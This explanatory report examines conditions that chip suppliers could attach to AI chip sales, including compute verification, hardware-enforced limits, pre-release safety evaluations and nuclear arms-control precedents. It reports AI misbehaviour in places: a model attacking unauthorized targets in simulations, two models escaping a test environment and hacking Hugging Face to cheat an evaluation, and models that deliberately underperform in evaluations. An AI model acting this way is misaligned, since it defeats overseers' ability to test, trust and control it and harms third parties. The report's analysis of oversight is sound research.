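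Power meters can make re-running the declared work more informative, but they can't replace it. In the worst case, the power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the machine could have done in the declared format. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format.) The strictest additional checks, which included re-running the declared work under the same operating conditions, reduced the figure to 5.9%. If 5.9% also applied to 100,000 H100s, their owner could still hide about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, nearly twice the limit.

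Inspectors could also check the data that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would hash all of this traffic. The operator would keep the original data, and inspectors would later check randomly chosen pieces of it in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The device should make it very hard to send a secretly trained model out through the monitored cables, but it would not stop anyone from training one. So far it is only a specification. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

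### Rules that the hardware applies

A supplier could also make forbidden work impractical. Chips that train one model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, whereas chips that serve a finished model mostly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups.

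According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cables between server racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second, whereas roughly 100 kilobytes a second per rack would be enough for current text services. Sending 10 gigabytes of updates would take a fortieth of a second at the higher speed and 28 hours at the lower.

Scher and Thiergart consider link limits one of the more promising methods because they need only small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code. Link limits would obstruct permitted training as well as prohibited training, so they suit a condition that allows only inference. They would also interfere with services that send a lot of video.

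A supplier that wanted to allow some large training runs and block others would need something more discriminating. One possibility is the sealed enclosure with a second processor that Petrie and colleagues designed, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. To enforce a training-run limit, the second processor, or guarantee processor, might work as follows:

1. The guarantee processor counts the operations that its chip performs on a model.
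2. It exchanges signed messages with the guarantee processors on the other chips in the run, and together they keep a total.
3. If the total reaches the limit, they stop the chips from continuing unless the developer has a licence for a larger run.
4. When training ends, they produce a signed statement that the model took less than the permitted amount, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the data.

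In Petrie and colleagues' proposal, anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. A flexHEG would act automatically, as an expiring licence does, so nobody would have to decide to punish a valued customer. It would also stop the run before the breach was complete.

The engineering is difficult, however. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same study, specifies that the guarantee processor must be fast enough for its checks, withstand hacking and physical attack, and have a reliable clock. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much it would slow a chip to pass all its traffic through another processor, which would also be a single point of failure.

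There are simpler ways to count operations. Petrie has proposed scattering 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with its own allowance of computation that runs down with use. They would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, but each would be exposed to physical attack. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory use, which would be the cheapest option. Ansari considers them the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because they were made for finding software faults and can be reached through the firmware.

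### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets inspectors two goals: to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. The second goal requires them to account for all the work in known data centres and to establish that nobody has a hidden one large enough to matter. Workload verification can cover known data centres but not hidden ones, because inspectors can't put sensors in a building they don't know about.

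Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks:

1. security features in the chips that record what they do
2. network taps that intercept data moving between chips
3. power meters and similar sensors, combined with re-running some of the work
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. intelligence gathering by governments

In principle, each layer could verify compliance alone, so an operator would have to defeat all six. An operator could probably circumvent the first three until engineers make substantial progress. The other three need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A chip supplier could make some use of these three layers now, for example by requiring buyers to let employees report violations directly to the supplier.

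Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research and development. They were still hopeful about verification, because inspectors with enough access to a data centre can often work without the technology that hasn't been developed yet. They also thought that one kind of flexHEG, fitted to existing chips, could be designed and tested in under two years.

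In an April 2026 review, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as needing research and lacking a working prototype, and found that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began in January 2027, such chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, which would leave suppliers with less power to insist on these mechanisms.

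### Spread-out training, reinforcement learning and old chips

A training-run limit is harder to check when the training is spread across many buildings. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could combine to train a large model, and they expect the technology for doing this to improve. One such site with H100s would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten together could do it in about two months, plus the time lost exchanging data. Inspectors therefore can't safely exempt small data centres.

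Re-running would help here, because a site that took part in a joint run could not reproduce its results from its own data alone. It would have to declare the updates it received from elsewhere, which would point inspectors to the other sites. But this works only if every site keeps records, and a supplier can demand records only from its own customers.

Link limits alone may not prevent reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and its developer adjusts the weights to favour the successful attempts. Much of the computation is ordinary generation, which needs little communication between chips. Shavit had already identified reinforcement learning as a problem for re-running. The Alignment Forum post suggests that inspectors may need to account for more than 95% of the computation on inference chips. Its author knew of no prototype that had reached that standard, but later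 added that strong enough methods could probably be developed at short notice.

Most chips already in use were sold without such conditions. Network taps and power sensors could be added to them, and re-running computations may not need new chips either. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on protecting the privacy of training data, describes a method for older chips. A separate, secure processor holds the official copy of the model and secretly chooses which training steps to repeat. The processor stops the run if the older chip's answer is too far from its own.

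As with offline licences, the supplier could refuse to sell new chips to owners of old ones unless they accept monitoring of the old ones. The old chips' share of the world's computing power will shrink as the total grows, but every chip sold before the new mechanisms are ready adds to the unmonitored stock.

### Security holes, trade secrets and lost sales

Any device that monitors a chip gives attackers another target. A buyer might extract the secret key and forge the chip's records, or a foreign intelligence service might use the device to spy on the buyer. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design for both sides to examine, though they accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. Publishing the design doesn't prove that the finished chip matches it. A survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite found that no single technique could give enough assurance that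 the two match against a highly capable adversary.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid part of the problem by not requiring both sides to trust the same processor. Simple optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that they receive only hashes. For monitoring in general, Ansari argues for a more modest standard than perfect protection. Nuclear inspectors use seals that show tampering, and a chip supplier could similarly treat signs of tampering as a breach. This is a good standard as long as the supplier can inspect the chips and is willing to act on what it finds.

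Trade secrets are harder to protect, because inspectors can't repeat a training run without its code and data. Shavit proposed repeating the run on a cluster that both sides trust, so that the inspectors learn only whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order" when the two sides are rival states. A commercial supplier and a buyer in a friendly country should find it easier to arrange, and might agree on an independent laboratory.

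Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and even the weights of models, so even power sensors, which look less intrusive, could expose a model. Their own method worked almost as well when they cut the number of measurements by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 a second. As a partial remedy, a buyer could therefore insist on a slow sensor, which would presumably reveal less.

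Buyers may also avoid monitored chips, just as the industry fears they will avoid chips that report their location. Baker and colleagues reply that verification could increase sales, because a government that could check how exported chips were used would have less need to ban exports to whole countries. This argument is persuasive for buyers in China, who may otherwise get no American chips. A German company can already buy the same chips without monitoring, so it would gain nothing by accepting monitoring unless every major supplier required it.

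Some of the hardware that a flexHEG needs may be developed for other reasons. AI developers want to keep thieves from copying their model weights, and Nvidia already sells chips with "confidential computing", which encrypts data during processing and can attest to the software the chip is running. Petrie and colleagues expect demand for this kind of security, together with export controls, to pay for many of the parts.

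## Safety evaluation of models as a condition of supply

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, so even a supplier that could check every training run would not know whether the finished models were dangerous. Developers and governments therefore also run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do harmful things, such as break into computer networks, or tends to behave badly, for example by deceiving its users. A supplier could make these evaluations a condition of buying chips.

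A buyer that agrees to "safety testing" could be making any of four promises, and a chip supplier would see very little evidence if the buyer broke one.

| Promise | How a buyer could break it | What the chip supplier would see | Who else would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let an outside evaluator test its models | Refuse, delay, or give access too limited to be useful | Nothing | The evaluator, at once |
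| Publish the results | Publish nothing, or leave out the bad results | A missing report, if it knows the model exists | The evaluator and the buyer's staff |
| Meet a standard | Say that a failing model passed | Nothing | Whoever ran the test |
| Hold back a model that fails | Release it anyway, or use it privately | A public release, but not the failed test | The evaluator, if the release is public; otherwise only staff and partners |

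Evaluator access is the easiest of these to enforce. An evaluator knows when a buyer has refused access and can tell the supplier, which can then stop the next delivery without proving anything about the model.

A standard is enforceable only if competent testers would agree on whether a model meets it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that states disagree about whether bias or misinformation makes a model unsafe. They see more agreement that nobody should lose control of a powerful model, but think even this goal needs a precise technical definition before hardware could check it automatically. A limit on a specific ability is easier to write into a licence. For example, a supplier could name a simulated network and bar the release of any model that breaks into it unaided.

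A promise to hold back a model depends on what counts as a release. The American developer Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model to selected partners three months before the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). A buyer that promised to test its models "before release" could argue that a restricted launch isn't a release.

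### A buyer that keeps every other promise

Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 20,000 H100s. Every chip responds to location pings from the right place, and the company has named all its customers, none of whom are barred. It has also promised to test every model before release. In March it sends a new model to a respected laboratory, which finds nothing alarming, and in April it starts selling the same model.

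The company could instead have done any of the following:

- trained the model further after the test and sold the changed version
- sent the laboratory an older, weaker model
- released a second model that the laboratory never saw
- trained a model on rented chips in another country and released it there
- downloaded someone else's untested model and sold it under its own name

In every case, the supplier's records would show 20,000 chips delivered, 20,000 replies to its pings and an unchanged list of customers. The company's electricity bill wouldn't distinguish the cases either, because a test that occupied 100 chips for a week would use about 0.01% of the 20,000 chips' time in a year.

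Very little extra training can make a model unsafe after it passes a safety evaluation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

The workload checks that Shavit proposed would catch some of these breaches. If the chips reported hashes of the weights in their memory, and the laboratory had recorded the hash of the model it tested, inspectors could tell if the company was running a different model. They would still not know what that model could do, and they would learn nothing about models on chips outside the scheme.

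### How much the developer has to cooperate

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows what a serious evaluation involves. AISI tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network that had stronger security than AISI's earlier simulated networks and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

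AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, and warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with the safeguards on, as the public uses them. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account would have tested the model and its safeguards together. If the model had refused to attack the network, the evaluator would not have known whether it lacked the ability or the safeguards had blocked it.

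When evaluators get access also matters. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports on tests run before the model's public release, with the classifiers that block cyberattacks turned off. GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorized targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI used other language models to simulate the whole scenario, so no real computers were at risk.

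In practice, only the developer can provide an unreleased model without its safeguards, because the chip supplier has neither the model nor any means of switching the safeguards off. A reluctant buyer could give the evaluator only the public product for two days and truthfully say that it had allowed an outside test. The supplier's condition would therefore have to specify which version of the model the evaluator receives, which safeguards are active, and how long the evaluator may work with it.

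A supplier would want models tested both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards measure what a thief could do with the model, or what anyone could do if the developer publishes the weights. Testing with safeguards on better indicates what ordinary customers can do.

Even a cooperative developer can't guarantee that a safety evaluation will give a sound result. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They did it to cheat on the evaluation. If nobody had noticed, the evaluators could have mistaken the cheating for skill at the task.

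### A certificate before each shipment

A supplier has the most leverage before delivery, so it could require an evaluator's certificate for each shipment. Such a scheme might work as follows:

1. The supplier, or the government that licenses it, approves a list of independent evaluators and can remove any of them.
2. The buyer receives its order in instalments.
3. Before each instalment, an evaluator certifies which models the buyer has released since the last one, giving the hash of each model, the access it had, the tests it ran and the results.
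4. The supplier ships the chips only if the certificate is complete and covers every model it has heard of.

The buyer then has to produce the evidence, and it delays its own chips if it refuses to cooperate. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, three months without a delivery would reduce a buyer's share from 10% to about 7.9%.

The certificate proves that an approved evaluator tested a particular file. The supplier still has to trust the buyer to declare all its models and to give customers the one the evaluator tested. Evaluators could open ordinary accounts and compare the answers with those of the tested model. Aarne and Petrie suggest comparing behaviour in this way, though they expect it to give only some confidence. Evaluators can't do this for a model the buyer keeps to itself. The supplier also loses its leverage once the buyer has all the chips it wants.

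Evaluators who depend on buyers for work may be lenient, as private export auditors might be. To reduce this risk, the supplier could choose the evaluator and charge every buyer the same fee. It would also need enough evaluators. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan. If a supplier demanded a full evaluation from every buyer of 1,000 chips, honest buyers would soon have to wait, and the supplier would be under pressure to approve them without one. It would be better to require certificates only from the few buyers able to train the most capable models.

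### Tests inside secured hardware

With an ordinary certificate, the supplier has to take the evaluator's word for which model it tested. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way for a processor to sign that information instead. They use a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the computer's owner can't read or alter:

1. The secure environment starts up and signs a statement of what software it is running, which both sides check.
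2. The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. Neither sees the other's material.
3. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score.
4. It publishes the statement in a public log.
5. When the model goes into service, another secure environment loads it only if its hash matches the one in the log. Users receive signed proof that their answers came from the audited model.

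The last step deals with a buyer who tests one model and sells another. A supplier could open an account and check the proofs itself. Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for a developer to train its model on the answers.

The prototype was much smaller in scale than a frontier evaluation. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit. The compressed model ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip without the protection. The cost of 100,000 tokens rose from $0.12 to $5.80. At those speeds, a test requiring 10 million tokens of output would take about nine weeks instead of 14 hours.

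Schnabl and colleagues think a version that runs on AI chips with suitable security features, such as the H100, could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. But in 2025 the technology didn't support running one model across several chips, which the largest models require.

Another problem is that an audit of a compressed model could underestimate a dangerous ability. The secure environment can prove that it made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full one 58.9%, partly because the full one could take in more text at once.

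Everyone involved also has to trust the company that made the secure hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Running the audit on several companies' hardware would let each side choose which company's signature to trust, but a flaw in any one company's hardware could then leak the model or the test. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, likewise expect such hardware to let auditors examine models without direct access to the weights. They list protection against tampering, possibly by states, among the unsolved engineering problems.

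Above all, a signed score is only as informative as the test behind it. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 500 prompts. By the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials), its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At a million such prompts a day, that is up to 6,000 harmful answers daily. Attackers would get harmful answers more often, because they look for the prompts that work. Schnabl and colleagues also cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. The misleading score from such a model would still carry a valid signature.

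Automated question sets are the easiest tests to run in a sealed environment. AISI's simulated network is a much more demanding test, but experts had to design it and interpret what the models did. According to Aarne and Petrie, checks that run entirely on the chip and reveal nothing else would need fully automated evaluations that nobody can game. They suggest that sessions with human testers could partly substitute for such evaluations by showing how a model behaves without revealing how it works.

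### Chips that run only approved models

A supplier could also sell chips that run only tested models. Aarne and Petrie propose this as one use for flexHEGs, the sealed chips with a second processor that enforces rules. The second processor could check each model's hash against a signed list and load the model only if its hash is listed. On these chips, the buyer couldn't swap a tested model for an untested one.

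Restricting chips to models whose weights match a list of fixed hashes would suit a company that only serves finished models. Training changes the weights at every step, so the restriction rules out all training, including a hospital's harmless adjustments to a model for its own records. Every update to a model would need a new entry. Whoever kept the list would also decide which developers' models could run on the chips, and would have to remove a model quickly if someone found a dangerous flaw in it.

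An approved model can still do harm. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that finds weaknesses in computer systems, which helps attackers as well as defenders. A buyer determined to run a forbidden model could also use chips without the restriction.

If only a few such chips existed, Aarne and Petrie would use them only for trustworthy evaluations of finished models. A supplier could then equip a few evaluation centres instead of altering every chip it sells. Its staff could check the models on the market against the signed results to find any that lack one.

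Private models would remain hidden. Aarne and Petrie doubt that many companies would spend huge sums on a model they couldn't offer to the public. That is reasonable for a company that makes its money by selling access, but it doesn't apply to an army or to a developer that wants its best model for its own research.

### The EU's power to evaluate by law

The European Union can demand access to a model without controlling any chips. *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if other information is insufficient to show that the developer is complying with the law. The office may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate serious risks from them. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

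The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to model weights, source code, the computers that host the model, and anything else the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't watch how evaluators test its model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

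The Commission has big advantages over a chip supplier. It deals directly with the company that has the model and can punish it for refusing access. It can also still threaten a developer that has all the chips it needs, because that developer presumably wants to keep its European customers, so L in the inequality d × a × w × L > G doesn't shrink when the last chip arrives.

The law lets the AI Office test models but doesn't require it to test each one before release, and it gives the Office little power over a model that a company uses only outside Europe. The Office's first formal step was only to request information from developers, which it did on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. ENISA waited three months for access to Mythos 5, which suggests that European bodies don't automatically get early access.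 However, ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and the model was released to partners before the AI Office had its new powers.

A chip supplier could copy the list of access rights from the EU's rules into its contracts and use the Commission's criteria for independent experts, which cover shared ownership, shared staff and any contracts with the developer in the previous 12 months. It could also refuse to supply new chips to any company that the Commission had fined for obstructing an evaluation. ASML, the EU's chokepoint supplier, is badly placed to do this because AI developers are not its customers.

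### The "Open-Weight Paradox" proposal

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, would use chip supply to make open-weight models safer. Anyone can download, run and alter these models. Gomes argues that restricting them without offering an alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips, foreign cloud services and unsupervised tools. As an alternative, Gomes proposes supplying more chips, with tamper-resistant verification built in, to countries that now have few. Manufacturers would gain customers, and governments would get records of how the chips were used.

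Gomes proposes three starting rules:

- Chips log every training run above a set size and sign the record.
- The most capable models run only as registered copies on chips that can attest to them.
- Chips report their compliance at regular intervals, and lose some of their abilities if they miss a report.

None of these rules requires anyone to test a model, and Gomes says they don't restrict what people may build or deploy. But Gomes wants regulators to include safety evaluations before release among the software safeguards that accompany the hardware. Under the international regime Gomes envisages, developers would also have to attest that they had completed these evaluations, which is a much weaker commitment than passing them.

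The rule about registered copies is hard to reconcile with openness, because people can't freely run and alter a model that runs only on approved chips, and if they can download usable weights, they can run them on any older chip. The technology is also immature. One of the prototypes that Gomes cites moved secure programs with at most 16 kilobytes of data between machines, whereas even the compressed Llama model in the audit experiment would take up about 4 gigabytes, 250,000 times as much.

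Gomes acknowledges that older chips will stay outside the system for years, and compares this to the gradual phase-out of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The comparison works for large training runs. If all new chips had the verification features and total computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, older chips would provide about 6% of that power after three years. But that would still be more than enough to strip the safeguards from a published model, which takes a few cents' worth of computing.

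The offer of more chips is the most promising part of the plan, because a country with few chips has a lot to gain from accepting verification. Rebuilding.tech similarly proposes that export rules vary with a chip's safety and security features, so that manufacturers have a commercial reason to add them. Petrie and colleagues also favour writing such features into export policy, but warn that suitable standards often don't exist, for example for tamper protection on AI chips. Without a standard that defines a feature, a licence could hardly require it.

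Governments have so far asked for things other than safety evaluations in return for chips. In August 2025 the United States let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Alper and Nellis later reported for Reuters on a draft US rule under which foreign countries might have to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees for exports of 200,000 chips or more. The reported conditions didn't include testing models.

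### Weights that are already public

A chip supplier can do very little about a model once its developer has published it. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and free programs let people run compressed versions on their own computers. A supplier can refuse to sell chips to a developer that publishes a dangerous model, but it can't retrieve the copies. The evaluation therefore has to come before publication and be judged on the model's results without safeguards.

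Caps on chip holdings and lists of approved models could still limit large-scale misuse, because running thousands of copies of a large model takes hardware that suppliers can count.

Withholding a dangerous model may also delay the release of similar models by less time than it used to. In AISI's tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks. Using models up to February 2026, AISI has since found a smaller gap, though it doesn't claim that open models will match later advances as quickly. If one developer withholds a model that fails its evaluation, another may publish a similar one within months unless it has made the same promise. DeepSeek, one of the best-known publishers of open-weight models, already serves customers on Huawei's chips, so an American supplier's threat to withhold chips will probably matter less to it each year.

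## Arms-control undertakings by governments

A supplier could also ask for promises from the buyer's government. A company can answer only for its own chips and models, but a government can make laws for every company on its territory. It also commands the army and the intelligence services, which no sales contract reaches. In return for chips, a government might undertake to:

- give up certain purposes, such as designing biological weapons with AI or letting AI decide on a nuclear launch
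- keep the country's computing power below a set amount
- prohibit training runs above a set size
- admit inspectors

A government's promise to admit inspectors is easier to check than its promises about computing power, training or purpose, because inspectors know the same day if they are turned away. Inspections can also make promises about computing power and training checkable, but they help much less with promises about purpose.

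### Promises with and without inspectors

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement on television and said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

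If the United States had made chip sales to China depend on that promise, the evidence of a breach would be inside China's military command systems, which foreign inspectors are unlikely to see. Even an inspector with access might struggle to identify a breach, because an officer who approves every target after a two-second glance is still "involved". Counting chips would not help either, since software that recommends a launch could run on a single server. Bessent did not link the promise to chip sales. He said only that competition over AI would not affect it, and that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

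The treaties on biological and chemical weapons both ban a purpose, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. When negotiators tried to add inspections in the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against them to protect its trade secrets, as Belfield recounts. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, governments have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

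Limits on quantity are easier to check, but outsiders can often measure the quantity only roughly. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismographs could detect a test of that size from thousands of kilometres away but could not measure its explosive yield exactly. American officials said the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two countries agreed to let each other take measurements at their test sites.

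A limit on AI training would need inspectors even more than a nuclear test ban does, because a training run produces no seismic waves to detect from a distance. A supplier can count the chips it sold and look for large data centres from outside, but most methods for confirming what the chips are computing require access to the building.

| Undertaking | Evidence without inspectors | What inspectors could add |
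|---|---|---|
| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | Leaks and intelligence | Very little, since no state would open its command systems |
| Limit on a country's computing power | Sales records, satellite images of large sites | A count of the chips, and visits to suspicious buildings |
| Ban on training above a set size | Leaks, and perhaps the release of a surprisingly capable model | Checks on the work done in known data centres |
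| Admission of inspectors | Any refusal, on the day it happens | – |

Inspectors can miss a great deal if the government decides where they may go. In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in nearby buildings the inspectors did not enter. A chip supplier should therefore ask for the right to visit places the government has not declared.

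North Korea shows the usefulness and limits of that right. In 1992 inspectors took samples that did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. Early the next year they asked to see two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Refusing the visit was itself a breach, so nobody had to prove that North Korea was building a bomb. But other governments could not find a penalty that persuaded it to change course permanently, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors help detect and attribute breaches, but enforcement still requires the supplier to have something to withdraw and the will to withdraw it.

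### Canada's reactor and India's test

Governments have supplied dangerous technology in return for a promise before. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave nobody the right to inspect it. In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India that Canada would not accept the use of its technology for any nuclear explosion. In May 1974 India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise.

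Canada easily detected the breach and traced it to India. It suspended nuclear aid within days and ended cooperation altogether in 1976, but it had too little left to withdraw. India already had the reactor, which it kept running until 2010, and it finished a half-built power reactor of Canadian design without Canada's help. The United States was unwilling to punish India and went on supplying fuel for another Indian power station for several years.

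The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose early members began meeting in 1975. Its first published guidelines, in 1978, required inspection of the goods its members exported. A buyer could still build other facilities itself and keep inspectors out of them. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the group agreed to supply countries without recognised nuclear weapons only if they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection.

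Chip suppliers could miss violations if they inspected only their own products. A government could run hospital software on imported Nvidia chips and use domestic Huawei chips for a forbidden training run. The Nvidia chips would pass every inspection, even though importing them had freed the Huawei chips for the forbidden run. To prevent this, suppliers would have to demand access to all the country's large data centres, whoever made the chips in them.

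The nuclear exporters did not always follow their rule. Russia sold India fuel in 2001 over the objections of most other members. In 2008, under strong American pressure, the group exempted India from the rule, although India had never joined the NPT and kept its military reactors closed to inspectors. In return, India repeated its pledge not to test weapons and agreed to open eight more power reactors to inspection.

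One can defend the exemption as a trade that put more reactors under inspection. But other buyers also learned from it that a sufficiently valuable partner can break the original promise, wait, and still get supplies. The United Arab Emirates' exemption from chip licences in July 2026 was similar in that the official reasons were also diplomatic and commercial.

Chips differ from reactors in ways that make promises harder to check. Seismographs across the region detected India's nuclear test, whereas the owner of a forbidden model could keep it secret indefinitely. Nuclear material also retains evidence of its past, which is how inspectors discovered that North Korea's account was false, but an H100 retains no evidence of what it computed last month unless something was recording it. A country with enough chips can also finish a forbidden training run in weeks, while India needed 14 years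 from the start of the CIRUS reactor to its test.

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adds that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Refusing to sell them therefore does more damage to innocent people, which makes suppliers more reluctant to refuse. But chips become outdated much faster than reactors. India ran its CIRUS reactor for another 36 years after breaking its promise. A country that broke a promise about chips could not stay near the AI frontier by running its existing data centres for that long.

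### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, premise by premise

Belfield modelled the Secure Chips Agreement on Article III of the NPT, which restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to countries that have not accepted international safeguards. An International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and participating states would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to certified countries. The case for it rests on four premises:

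1. A few countries control the supply.
2. Buyers keep needing new chips.
3. An agency can tell which countries comply.
4. The suppliers will act together.

**Few suppliers.** Belfield counts five countries as essential to the chip supply: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Threatening to cut off supply can encourage buyers to smuggle chips or build their own industry, as China is doing. Belfield argues that today's export controls already create that incentive, and that an independent supply chain remains years or even decades away. Huawei's small output supports that estimate for now. A country that can get chips by complying also has less reason to build its own industry than one that is barred whatever it does.

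The threat of cutting off chip supply depends on a country continuing to need new chips. Old chips remain useful to a country that wants only a fixed level of capability, so a stockpile weakens the threat. Suppliers can respond by selling in instalments and by restricting chipmaking machines more tightly than chips. Scher and colleagues point out that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, whereas a country that acquires a chip factory can keep making chips for many years after it leaves an agreement.

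No certifying agency exists for AI, and the nuclear one, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), took a long time to become effective. It dates from 1957, but states did not settle its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. An AI agency would also have trouble comparing countries' laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions had not converged on one form of regulation. Only the European Union and South Korea defined the models they regulate by a property of the model combined with a numerical threshold.

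Belfield proposes starting with the chips and leaving certification until later. Six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) could report transfers to a registry. Suppliers would then establish a chain of custody, in which the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, and auditors would check the registry at random. Hardware security features would follow. Suppliers would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the final stage. This order is sensible because the registry would help enforce conditions on location and quantity even if governments never created the agency.

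Each exporter is tempted to sell when the others refuse. During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway nevertheless sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Belfield argues that governments regulating their own AI developers would not want to supply chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by having no such rules.

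Another reply is that most holders of chokepoints in the AI supply chain cannot replace one another, whereas nuclear exporters could. Russia, for example, could sell India what others would not. But a country that got only South Korean memory or only a Dutch lithography machine could not make an advanced AI chip. This reply seems stronger to the extent that the supply chain stays as it is. The bigger danger is that the United States, which licenses the finished product, exempts a favoured buyer. The Netherlands and South Korea could then object only by threatening the supply of everyone's chips.

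Belfield also recognises that the agreement, like the NPT, could look unfair to countries on the wrong side of it, and names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent the limits. China is a harder case. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China, but argues that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to advanced chips. That offer was more attractive in 2024 than it is now, because China can already buy H200s without admitting inspectors, and its government has been turning away many of those chips.

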